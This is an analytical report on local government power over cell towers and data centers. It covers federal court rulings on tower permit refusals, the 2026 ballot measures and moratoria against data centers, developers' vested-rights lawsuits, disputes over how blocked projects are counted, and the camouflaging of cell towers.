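Seven federal appeals courts use some version of the test, according to Baker Donelson's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Significant Gap Test for Individual Permit Denials* (2026). Supporters argue that Congress banned an effect, and a refusal's effect depends on what happens to phone service. Truth on the Market's *The Roswell Loophole* (2026), a blog post critical of the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, adds that the search for alternatives shows whether the town caused the gap. If another site would have worked, the carrier could have closed the gap itself.

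The test can involve a federal judge in the details of a tower's design. In a 2026 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Vertex Towers wanted to build a 150-foot tower in the town of Hampton with room for four carriers. The town argued that a 110-foot tower for three carriers would close the same gap. The judge described his job as deciding "just how tall a cell tower needs to be."

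Totenberg found that T-Mobile had met both parts of the test as of 2010. But its evidence stopped in early 2011, and other sites or shared towers might have become available since then, so she sent the application back to the city instead of ordering it to issue the permit. The city held another hearing in July 2017 and refused again.

T-Mobile went back to court, and the case was partway through a hearing in September 2018 when the FCC adopted its broader view of effective prohibition. T-Mobile asked Totenberg to stop the hearing and rule in its favor. She paused the case while other courts reviewed the FCC's order, and the case did not resume until late 2022. In 2023 she ruled that the new standard could not apply to a refusal from 2017. She also thought the FCC had probably misread the Act, but precedent barred a trial judge from deciding that. After a trial under the older test, the court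 found that T-Mobile still had a gap and no viable alternative, and ordered Roswell to issue the permit.

### One word in the Act

Neither side had asked the Eleventh Circuit to drop the gap test. The judges themselves asked whether refusing a single permit counts as "regulation", the word Congress used in the clause on effective prohibition. In *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell, Georgia*, decided on May 21, 2026, Chief Judge William Pryor wrote that it does not.

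Pryor began with dictionary definitions of regulation as control by rule. He reasoned that a board that turns down one application is applying a rule or using its discretion, so a carrier that objects should challenge the rule. He also thought Congress deliberately used different words in neighboring clauses, writing "decision" where it required towns to give written reasons for refusing a permit and "regulation" where it barred discrimination and effective prohibition.

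Pryor also argued that one refusal cannot show that a town has prohibited service. If a town refuses a tower at site A, the carrier might still be able to build at site B or C, and only the town's rules, or the way it applies them, can show whether it could. Courts using the gap test had run into this problem when they tried to decide how many other sites a carrier must rule out, and some openly relied on policy to set the limit. Pryor took this as a sign that the judges were no longer interpreting the statute.

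A carrier in the Eleventh Circuit can still challenge a zoning ordinance, or an unwritten rule if it can prove one from a town's behavior. Pryor gave the example of a town that has refused permits at sites A, B and C and would probably refuse them at D, E and F.

T-Mobile objected that no court had read the Act this way in thirty years. Pryor replied that the other courts had assumed the answer without explaining it. The company also pointed out that the Act lets a carrier sue over "any final action", which plainly includes a refusal. Pryor answered that an individual refusal can violate the Act if the rule behind it does.

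The more serious objection is that a town can now keep carriers out by refusing one permit at a time, giving a different local reason each time and never adopting a rule that a court could strike down. Truth on the Market calls the result a moratorium in all but name. Pryor answered that a carrier could prove that such a town was following an unwritten rule, and that if this wasn't enough, Congress could amend the Act.

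Pryor's reading of "regulation" is stronger than his answer to this objection. Congress did use two different words, and even the Third Circuit, which uses the gap test, has admitted that the test is hardly "tethered to the text". But proving a pattern is expensive. A carrier would have to find several sites for the same gap, go through an application and a hearing for each, and lose often enough to show a pattern. Few carriers would do that for one neighborhood. They would also find little to challenge in the text of an ordinance that leaves most of the decision to the board's judgment. Roswell's ordinance had nine factors for the council to consider.

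An unwritten ban may be hard to prove in Roswell. The city refused the fire station site once and the lakeside lot twice, but T-Mobile already had 19 antenna sites there in 2010. The appeals court sent the case back so that both sides could gather evidence under the new reading.

The decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The law firm Baker Donelson advises carriers to document patterns of refusals in those states, and thought the Supreme Court might take the case to settle the split. No rehearing or Supreme Court petition appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A party normally has 90 days to petition, and an extension can add up to 60 more, so unless someone sought rehearing, the deadline for an immediate petition passed by mid-October. T-Mobile could still raise the issue after a final judgment.

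### Westlake, Texas, and the missing reasons

Westlake, near Fort Worth, lost its tower case under the rule that Roswell's case had established. It is the wealthiest town in Texas, according to Wireless Estimator's *Westlake, Texas refuses to surrender* (2026). In 2022 the town leased space at its fire station to Vertical Bridge, which builds towers and rents them to carriers. The company had cut the planned height from 150 feet to 130 and added a limestone finish to match the station. Then an election replaced the mayor and all but one council member. In July 2024 the new council refused the permit by a unanimous voice vote.

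When Vertical Bridge asked for a written decision, the town's lawyer replied that there was none and that the minutes would be available once approved. The minutes recorded the motion and the vote but not the council's reasons. Vertical Bridge sued, and in March 2025 the council adopted a 24-page resolution explaining its refusal of eight months earlier.

Some of the reasons in the resolution might have held up in court. The town put the tower's height at 134 feet, more than twice the area's 65-foot limit. It also cited views, property values and other possible sites, and hired an expert who thought two 80-foot towers would give the same or better coverage. Vertical Bridge's expert measured a coverage gap of about 3.5 square miles and said small antennas would not be a reasonable way to fill it. The court did not have to decide between the experts because Magistrate Judge Bill Davis concluded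 in December 2025 that the resolution came far too late, in a report that FindLaw published as *Vertical Bridge Development, LLC v. The Town of Westlake, Texas*. On February 4, 2026, the district judge adopted his report and ordered the town to grant the permit.

Courts usually order the town to issue the permit, although the Act does not specify a remedy. This is a severe penalty for a paperwork failure, since the tower goes up even though no court has weighed the town's objections. Davis reasoned that sending the application back would only let the town "paper over" its violation. Roswell's history partly supports his view. When Totenberg sent T-Mobile's application back in 2016, the city took nine months to refuse it again, and the litigation went on for nearly nine more years. But a town that made an honest mistake might reach a better decision the second time, and the First Circuit has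 left room for sending an application back when a board acted promptly and in good faith.

Westlake also tried to defeat the lawsuit by arguing that the lease had ended, so a court-ordered permit would leave the company with nowhere to build. Under its terms, the lease ended automatically if a refusal of the permit became "final and unappealable". Davis agreed that a court cannot make a town lease its land. But he ruled that the lease was still in force while the company's lawsuit was pending, because otherwise any town could escape the Act by signing a lease designed to expire on refusal. The town appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which had not ruled when Wireless Estimator reported on the case in June 2026. If the town wins there, the argument over the coverage gap will probably have to be settled after all.

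### Land the city owns

Towns have more freedom over land they own and have not already leased. Huntington Beach required a public vote under a 17-year-old charter amendment, which said that both the council and the voters had to approve any construction on city property costing more than $100,000. According to Kelley Drye, the city approved a T-Mobile subsidiary's antennas in a park, then discovered that the project would cost more than that and told the company it needed a public vote.

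The Ninth Circuit ruled for the city. It read some of the Act's limits as applying to land use rules made by local officials and others as applying to officials' decisions on individual applications. The voters were doing neither, and because they did not have to apply any criteria and nobody could appeal the result, the court treated the vote as outside the zoning process.

This is a much stronger veto than the one Roswell's council had. Voters need no written record, and they can refuse an antenna for any reason, including a fear of radiation. But the case concerned only city property, and the court's reasoning may not protect a public vote on a tower planned for private land. (Residents have started to use ballot measures against data centers too, where there is no comparable federal law to get around.)

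Refusing public land can also backfire. When Roswell turned down the fire station roof, T-Mobile moved its project to a lot among houses, where the city could refuse only within the limits of the Act. A council that has decided it wants the tower can lease its own land and set the height and design in the contract.

### What power is left, and who can use it

Local governments have kept more power over new towers than carriers' complaints suggest, despite thirty years of federal limits. A town can still refuse a tower that would spoil a view, if it has evidence of the harm, and it can keep carriers off town-owned land. In Alabama, Florida and Georgia, a carrier can no longer overturn a single well-documented refusal by proving a gap in its coverage. Elsewhere, the same refusal can fail if the carrier shows that no better site exists.

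To use the procedural part of this power, a town needs only a clerk who can finish the minutes on time and a lawyer who knows about the 2015 ruling. But nine years after the ruling, a town where the average household income is about $508,000 made the mistake Roberts had worried unwary hamlets would make. A small town with a part-time attorney could do the same.

Defending a refusal on the merits costs much more. Where the gap test applies, a town that disputes a carrier's coverage maps needs its own radio engineer and possibly a trial. Even if it owes no damages, it must pay its own lawyers and experts. The Eleventh Circuit's reading shifts much of that cost to the carrier, which must now investigate a town's whole pattern of decisions. Small towns in the circuit's three states may gain more from the ruling than Roswell, because they were the least able to pay for a fight over radio coverage.

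Long litigation also favors whoever can keep paying for it. Roswell lost in the trial court in 2012, in 2016 and again after the trial, yet T-Mobile still has no order entitling it to build. People near the site have lived without the tower for sixteen years, while T-Mobile's customers nearby have gone without the better coverage it was meant to provide. A poorer town with an equally good case might well have given up after the first loss, ending its refusal after two years.

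## The 2026 votes and bans against data centers

Huntington Beach was unusual in requiring a public vote on antennas. Councils and zoning boards decided most tower disputes, and the losing side went to court. Opponents of data centers have taken many disputes directly to voters. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a summary for the election reference site Ballotpedia, lists 41 local measures on November 3 and six earlier ones. The side that wanted limits won 46 of the 47.

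### Port Washington, Monterey Park and November 3

Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a small Milwaukee suburb where Vantage Data Centers plans a campus that President Trump has backed. On April 7, 2026, its residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to limit tax subsidies for large projects, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The subsidies come through tax incremental districts, which let a city spend the extra property tax from a new development on that development's costs. The city must now ask voters before it creates a district that is worth $10 million or more or has project costs above $10 million.

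Any AI data center would exceed that threshold, so a developer who wants the subsidy needs voters' approval first. The measure doesn't change zoning, so a developer can still build without a vote by forgoing the subsidy. It also applies only to future projects (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*), so it came too late to affect the Vantage campus.

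Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, banned all data centers in June. The investment firm HMC StratCap had proposed a 247,000-square-foot data center less than 500 feet from the nearest home. It would have used three times as much electricity as the whole city, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers*. The company withdrew in March after a public outcry, and the city council banned data centers by ordinance. Residents then approved a ban at the ballot, with 86% in favor in the early count and no formal campaign against it. A later council could have repealed the ordinance, but only another ballot measure can undo the voter-approved ban.

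The November results cover a wide range of measures, some of them much weaker than a ban.

| Measure on November 3 | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Zoning for areas that had none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
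| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from subsidized developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Rezoning land for a data center | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Failed |
| Adding data centers as an allowed use | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
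| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

Developers won only in Harwood, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments, including data centers. That vote was about procedure, but voters rejected every measure to support a data center or make room for one.

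Nine of the 41 measures were advisory. The four measures in Wilmington immediately overturned the rezoning of land for a proposed $6 billion data center. Grove City's measure resembles a zoning code more than a ban, because it requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, partly because its constitution makes it easy for residents to amend a city charter, as residents of Trenton found.

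### What the votes show about public opinion

The results overstate how uniform opinion is, because a measure usually gets on the ballot where opponents have already organized. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives. Across all the November measures, 77% of voters took the side against data centers. A vote in a town that nobody had canvassed might be closer. Many of the bans also passed in towns with no data center built or planned, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposes the bans, so voters there gave up little by saying no.

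Some opponents never got a vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, they needed 15,611 valid signatures to challenge a 2,615-acre data center zone and collected 21,029. In June a state judge ruled that the county's charter does not allow a referendum on a zoning ordinance, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*. A Missouri judge blocked a vote on data center tax incentives in Independence on similar grounds. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Whether residents can vote on a data center depends heavily on the wording of their city or county charter.

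Polls avoid the problem of selection, but their results depend on the question. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025, cites a survey in which most Americans supported building data centers in general but were skeptical about one in their own community. In late 2025 an Ipsos survey found nearly half of Americans opposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. Reason reported that in exit polls at the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, more than half of voters named data centers among their top issues. That question doesn't record which side a voter is on, although the ballot results leave little doubt about most of them.

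Opposition to data centers comes from both parties. Data Center Watch reviewed public statements by elected officials in districts with large projects and found that 55% of the officials who opposed them were Republicans. Republicans more often objected to tax breaks and Democrats to environmental harm, while both parties worried about the power grid. Residents most often complained about higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and lost green space.

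Some activists also oppose AI itself, according to *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026), though that motive is almost absent from state bills. Voters can still reject a data center for that reason. The Act bars a town from refusing a tower out of fear of radiation, but no federal law limits the reasons for refusing a data center, and voters don't have to explain their votes.

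### Trenton, Ohio, and the right to finish

Trenton is a city in southwestern Ohio with about 8,200 registered voters. In 2025 it changed its zoning to allow data centers in an industrial district. The real estate company Prologis then planned a 250-megawatt data center there, called Project Mila, of nearly one million square feet. Press reports have linked the project to Amazon Web Services. The city issued a zoning certificate on December 16, 2025. A neighbor appealed the approval of the site plan in April 2026 and lost in June.

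In July 2026, residents then filed a petition to amend the city's charter to ban data centers larger than 25 megawatts, which is enough to power fewer than 250 of the AI racks that Epoch AI describes. The city council refused to put the amendment to a vote because, it said, the petition needed signatures from 10% of registered voters, or 820, and had only 336. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled on September 1 that the state constitution requires signatures equal to only 10% of the votes cast in the last city election. Since 1,277 people had voted, 128 signatures were enough, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026).

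The amendment passed with about 80% of the vote (Knobel 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). On November 9, lawyers for the residents demanded that the city revoke the zoning certificate. Prologis sued the city in federal court three days later.

Prologis mainly argues that it has *vested rights*, meaning that a government cannot take away permission to build once an owner has relied on it far enough. In most states, the owner must have a valid permit and have spent substantial money in good faith because of it. Prologis says it meets these conditions because the city approved the use of the land in writing and the company has since spent more than $42 million (Giella 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). It therefore argues that applying the new limit to Project Mila would be unconstitutional.

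Ohio law favors Prologis. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), the state's supreme court held that an owner who applies for a building permit under the existing zoning is entitled to it even if the city changes the zoning afterward. The project company told the Ohio Supreme Court that it had already spent $38 million, the Herald-Star (2026) reported in August, so it had spent most of the $42 million before the vote. Some of that spending may have come after the neighbor's appeal or the petition had warned the company of trouble, and $42 million is a small share of the cost of a 250-megawatt data center, which normally runs to billions. These may be the residents' best arguments, but they seem weaker than the company's. If Prologis wins, the 25-megawatt limit will still apply to the next developer.

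Construction is continuing during the lawsuit, according to Knobel's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026). This helps Prologis because judges are reluctant to order a company to tear down a building it started with a valid permit.

The residents also doubt that the city will defend their amendment. City officials approved the project, kept issuing permits during the appeal and fought the petition in court. A local activist, Lorie Blankenship, has accused them of lacking transparency. The city says it will defend against the lawsuit. But on November 19 a group of residents asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "share a common goal", as Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*.

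A case in Michigan shows why they acted quickly. Saline Township refused a data center for Oracle and OpenAI, and the developer, Related Digital, sued. The township settled, and the $7 billion project went ahead. A nearby landowner who objected to the settlement tried to join the case, but the judge ruled that she had no right to intervene in a closed case, according to Planet Detroit.

### Why developers sue without a federal law

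A carrier that loses a zoning vote can sue under the 1996 Act. Data center developers have no such statute, so they rely on vested rights and other constitutional claims. In Monroe Township, New Jersey, which banned data centers in April 2026, Hexa Builders argues that the township denied it equal protection by treating its project differently from similarly sized warehouses. It also claims the ban violates its right to free speech. The company is seeking $300 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

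The free speech claim seems unlikely to succeed, and courts rarely find that a zoning decision violates equal protection. But the demand for money could still frighten a small town. Under the 1996 Act, a town that wrongly refuses a tower usually has to issue the permit but doesn't owe damages. No law gives that protection to a town that refuses a data center.

Developers have sued over moratoria too. In Gibraltar, Michigan, Raeden and its partner claim that the city adopted a one-year moratorium to stop their 100-megawatt project. A legal expert told Planet Detroit that moratoria usually hold up in court and that the lawsuit may be a way to get the city to negotiate. Urbana, Ohio, adopted a 12-month moratorium in March and later repealed the zoning that had allowed data centers on the site Thor Equities wanted. Thor responded by suing the city in federal court, according to Peak of Ohio's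 *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project*. Thor's case will partly depend on how far its project had progressed before the repeal, which is also the central question in Trenton.

### New rules and old applications

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new zoning rules for data centers in October 2026. On November 12, its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data center on a site of nearly seven acres, over residents' objections. The developers had filed their plans before the rules changed, and the commission's chairman, Rob Melosky, said members had to judge the application under the old ordinance. Pennsylvania's planning statute generally requires commissions to apply the rules in force at filing, whether or not the developer has spent anything on construction. The developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible,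 though the law does not require it. They still need state approvals for sewer and stormwater plans before they can get building permits.

Without this protection, no one could safely plan a building, because the rules might change between the application and the decision. But it also means that a project is often exempt from the rules it prompted. Residents usually learn about a data center from its application, so the developer has already filed by the time they persuade the council to act. A developer who expects new rules also has a reason to file early.

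Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has more data centers than any other American county, and until recently many of them needed no public hearing. On March 18, 2025, its supervisors ended by-right approval and required a special exception, which the board must vote on, according to Schneider and Stolley (2025), in *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development*. The supervisors exempted 23 projects already in development.

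Two supervisors, Juli Briskman and Laura Tekrony, later proposed putting those projects through the new process too. In September 2026 the board delayed the vote and asked the county attorney for advice because it feared lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. In November the board paused approvals of data centers and electrical substations for 12 months, according to Cornfield (2026), *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*. Pausing substations may matter as much as pausing the buildings, because a data center can't run without a grid connection. A pause on new approvals doesn't cancel approvals a developer already has.

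### Councils, counties and states

Most local limits come from elected officials rather than a public vote. Bayonne, New Jersey, banned data centers in August 2026, after more than 30 other municipalities in the state had done so (Brodner, 2026, *Bayonne says no to new data centers*). The mayor had campaigned for the ban. Groton, Connecticut, started with a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500 (AI Now Institute, *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*). The 12,500-square-foot limit is a little over one-twentieth the size of the building proposed in Monterey Park.

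A county's legal power to pause data center development varies by state. Maryland law gives many counties broad authority to govern themselves. Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026, and Montgomery, Frederick and Baltimore counties had shorter pauses, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which a county has only the powers that the state has given it. Loudoun County's pause may therefore be easier to challenge than a similar one in Maryland.

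New York has imposed a statewide moratorium on data centers, and Maine came close. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring of 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. Some Maine towns then acted themselves, and three local moratoria and a partial ban succeeded in the state in November. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium in the summer of 2026, and the state plans to use the time to write new rules. Trump condemned the moratorium in July and said Hochul opposed data centers for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*).

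State legislatures have mostly preferred regulation to bans. Bernard counted 47 data center measures that states had enacted or adopted in their current sessions by the end of July 2026. Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut back tax incentives. About 11% of the bills in these sessions offered new or larger incentives, down from about 32% in his review a year earlier. Bernard doubts that studies and modest regulations will do much to slow construction.

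### Who counts the blocked projects

Data Center Watch estimates that opponents blocked or delayed $156 billion of projects in 2025, and most of the totals in news stories also come from it. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to large data centers and sells detailed reports, including one on the second quarter of 2025 for $2,500. The firm benefits when the risk looks large, though its clients also have reason to want accurate numbers.

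Data Center Watch searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputed projects and adds up their investment value. It counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and as delayed if its original schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The firm warns that blaming opposition alone for the delays "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since developers also wait for power, financing and equipment.

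Data Center Watch's first report, which runs to March 2025, gives separate totals of $18 billion for projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion for projects they had delayed. Most of the blocked value came from one $14 billion project in Arizona that the developer, Tract, withdrew in May 2024. Three months later Tract announced a similar project nearby. Data Center Watch still counts the first one as blocked because it treats a new proposal at a different location as a separate project. More than half of the delayed value came from a $24.7 billion campus in Prince William County, Virginia, where residents had sued.

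Projects can be delayed even after they are approved. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion data center by three votes to two in October 2024, but it was still on the list of delayed projects the following March because it needed a substation and power lines that opponents could fight. The list also includes a $750 million campus in Fort Worth that the city council had approved over its zoning commission's objection.

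The latest count is much larger. In the first three months of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The firm's public summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and news outlets often dropped the word "delayed". The headline in Tom's Hardware, for example, described all 75 projects as "successfully blocked". If the proportions were the same as in the first report, opponents would have blocked only about $37 billion of the $130 billion.

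Some delays are short and cheap compared with the project. In May 2026 a Minnesota judge halted a $1 billion data center planned for Google because of doubts about its environmental review. The developer estimated that the delay could cost it $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. The $5 million is about half a percent of the project's price.

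### What companies built anyway

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that opposition has hardly affected construction so far. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through satellite images and local filings. In the six months before June 2026, the firm's forecast of what would be built in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1% for data centers that the largest technology companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and rent out.

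They attribute the gap between these forecasts and the headlines to which projects fail. Developers have announced far more data centers than anyone will build, often without financing, equipment orders or a grid connection. Opponents often defeat rezonings for these projects but rarely stop one that a company has already paid for. Moratoria also tended to pass in places with little planned development. Maine had less than 5 megawatts in development when its legislature voted to halt construction.

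Other trackers disagree about the scale of the delays. Sightline Climate estimated that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due worldwide in 2026 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline mostly follows large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. SemiAnalysis has an interest in the dispute because it sells its own forecasts to investors, but satellite images are better evidence of construction than press releases.

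SemiAnalysis found a major exception in Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The campus needed permits for its own gas power plants, and the state ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then required a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029. Opponents delayed the project by contesting its power supply, whereas a cell tower can draw power from an ordinary utility line.

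Opponents have also won in places where developers badly want to build. In July 2026 Prince William County's supervisors unanimously rejected a plan for nearly 2,000 acres of data centers (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026). In October Amazon dropped its plans for data centers on a former university campus in Loudoun County (Alnwick, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*, 2026). Loudoun's pause followed in November, five months after Knuhtsen and colleagues described moratoria as a problem for places without data centers.

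A data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to completion, so most of those opening in 2026 and 2027 got their land and permits before the votes. Any drop in construction caused by the bans and pauses should appear around 2028 or later, and there may be none if developers find other places to build.

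## Camouflage: imitation trees, plain buildings and secret developers

The bans and pauses of 2026 give data center developers a reason to avoid notice. Cell phone carriers had a similar reason in the 1990s, and many disguised their towers. In 1992, Larson Camouflage of Tucson, Arizona, built the first tower made to look like a tree, as the media scholar Lisa Parks recounts in *Around the Antenna Tree*. Competitors soon sold towers shaped like church steeples, minarets, grain silos and the stump of a tree struck by lightning.

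Data center developers can disguise their buildings too, but they rely more on keeping the company's name, and often the project's purpose, from the public until late in the process. Cell carriers made little use of this kind of secrecy.

### Pines, flagpoles and steeples

An imitation pine, or monopine, is a steel monopole with cladding molded to look like bark and artificial branches bolted on. The branches and their plastic needles partly hide the antennas near the top. The antennas need a clear path to people's phones, so the pole usually has to rise above the real trees around it, as T-Mobile's proposed pine in Roswell would have done.

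The upper part of a flagpole tower is a fiberglass shell that hides the antennas and lets radio waves through. The shell has to be slim enough to pass for a flagpole, so it holds few antennas at each level. A second carrier has to put its antennas below the first carrier's, where their signals don't reach as far.

Builders hide antennas in a steeple by replacing some of its wood or metal covering with fiberglass panels painted to match. The carrier pays the church rent, and its antennas can be no higher than the steeple unless the congregation agrees to a taller one.

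*Stealth Towers* (Dodge 2001) explains why imitation pines fool fewer people than steeples with antennas inside. A disguised tower still has to be tall, carry up to three companies' equipment and leave room inside for wires. Flagpoles are already stiff and steeples already tall, so neither has to change much to hold antennas. An imitation tree looks wrong because it has a thick, straight trunk, sparse branches and the same foliage all year.

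According to Parks, a disguise can cost up to $200,000, which is in the range of what a plain tower costs to build. It also limits later upgrades. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the FCC that 5G antennas have built-in radios and give off much more heat than older ones, so a carrier often can't seal them inside a shroud. They also take up more room. A slim flagpole designed for 4G may therefore be limited to 4G unless the owner can widen it. ICLE was arguing for the carriers' side, but heat and space are problems in any narrow enclosure.

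Local governments used both rewards and requirements to get cell towers disguised. PlannersWeb (1997) suggested that towns offer tax abatements for camouflaged towers. Redmond, Washington, required concealment in residential districts, and Roswell's ordinance required T-Mobile to disguise its tower. Albemarle County, Virginia, tells officials to refuse a wireless facility unless its design minimizes its visibility.

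Sprint applied in 2002 and 2003 to put ten antennas along streets in Palos Verdes Estates, California, and the city approved eight. *Palos Verdes Estates' Aesthetics Topple Cell Phone Antennas* (CP&DR, 2009) reports that the Ninth Circuit held that California law allows a city to consider appearance. Because a town could lawfully refuse a tower for its appearance but not for its radiation, a carrier seeking a board's approval did best to spend its money on making the tower look better.

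### When a bigger antenna spoils the disguise

A town that approves a disguised tower expects it to stay disguised, but the Spectrum Act requires the town to approve later changes unless they are substantial. The FCC's 2014 rules count a change as substantial if it would "defeat the concealment elements" of the structure, but they don't define that phrase. The more broadly a town can interpret the phrase, the more enlargements it can refuse.

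Some towns have interpreted concealment broadly. According to ICLE, AT&T complained that an Oregon city treated an antenna's height as a concealment element, and that a New York town objected to a cable on the outside of a lattice tower because the original cables ran inside. T-Mobile failed to get permission to widen a shroud from 18 inches to 38. Verizon faced an objection to the "branch density" of an imitation pine.

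The FCC tried to settle the question in 2020 with a declaratory ruling, which is an agency's formal statement of what its existing rules mean. It defined a concealment element as a feature that is meant to make a facility look like something other than a wireless tower and that the locality approved in its earlier review. Under the ruling, a change defeats concealment only if a reasonable person would no longer find the disguise effective. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sent this part of the ruling back. The judges thought it contradicted the 2014 rules, so the FCC had to propose it as a new rule and take public comment. The agency did so in its 2025 proposal, *Build America*.

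Suppose a town approved a monopine on the condition that it stay below the tops of the surrounding trees, and the owner now wants to add 15 feet. Under the proposal, the town couldn't use that condition to block an increase in height that the rules otherwise allow. The tree line would be a condition on the tower's placement, not part of its disguise, because, the FCC reasons, the owner can't replace a grove of mature trees with a taller one. The monopine would count as disguised as long as a reasonable person still thought the design worked.

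The proposal gives towns more authority when the owner can easily restore the concealment. If a town required a three-foot shroud over a three-foot antenna, it couldn't stop the owner from installing a four-foot antenna, but it could ask for a four-foot shroud if one is practical. It could also ask the owner to make reasonable efforts to extend a fence that the original permit required.

The reasonable person test works better for steeples than for towers disguised as pines. Many of these monopines never fooled anyone, so a town will struggle to show that a change ruined the disguise. Towns with the worst disguises would then have the least protection against bigger towers.

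BBK (2025), a law firm that advises local governments, objected that the FCC would "improperly expand" the requests that towns must approve. Carriers answer that without a clear definition of concealment, a town can apply the term to almost any feature. The law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* lists no final rule on the FCC's December 17 agenda.

### Whether disguise calmed the neighbors

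Brian Josef of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, told AARP (2010) that camouflage, or "stealth solutions," was one of the ways carriers were trying to appease residents. There is little evidence that it worked, and most of that evidence comes from individual disputes.

In some of those disputes, disguising the tower did not overcome opposition. In Roswell, more than 900 people signed a petition against a proposed tower disguised as a pine. White Plains, New York, rejected a tower that a federal appeals court called a "man-made evergreen", and the court let the refusal stand in 2005. According to Governing's *Cell Towers*, the judges noted that a similar tree on a nearby parkway had become a landmark that commuters knew well.

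Other opponents wanted a better disguise. A resident of Fountain Hills, Arizona, wrote to the Fountain Hills Times that a shrouded antenna planned for a church looked like a toilet paper roll stuck on a chopstick. The resident wanted the carrier to move it to a commercial area or, failing that, to build it into the steeple or use four thick flagpoles. An opponent like this one might not have objected if the carrier had proposed the steeple at the start.

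These cases can't settle the question, because successful disguises are rarely reported. People don't write to newspapers about antennas they haven't noticed, and a hearing on a few fiberglass panels in a steeple rarely makes the news. Parks reports that people had filed at least 500 formal complaints about towers by 2005, but that total doesn't separate disguised towers from plain ones.

Convincing disguises helped carriers in court because they removed the evidence a board needs to refuse a tower, as Mequon found with one disguised as a flagpole.

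*Cell Phone Towers as Visual Pollution* (2009), by the Notre Dame law professor John Copeland Nagle, discusses the harm that camouflage is meant to prevent. In a longer article that year, Nagle pointed out that "pollution" once had a broad meaning that included moral harm, as well as the narrow one that covers air, water and nature. Most environmental law deals with the narrow kind. As Ruhl and Salzman observe in *John Nagle's Scholarship on the Meanings of Pollution*, Nagle recognized that the tools of environmental law work poorly for protecting views, including from cell towers.

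A regulator can measure the soot from a chimney and set a limit, but can't measure the ugliness of a view, and neighbors may disagree about whether it is ugly at all. Disguising a cell tower avoids this problem because the visual harm comes entirely from seeing the tower. But the radio waves that many neighbors actually feared still pass through a fiberglass steeple, as they must for the phones to work.

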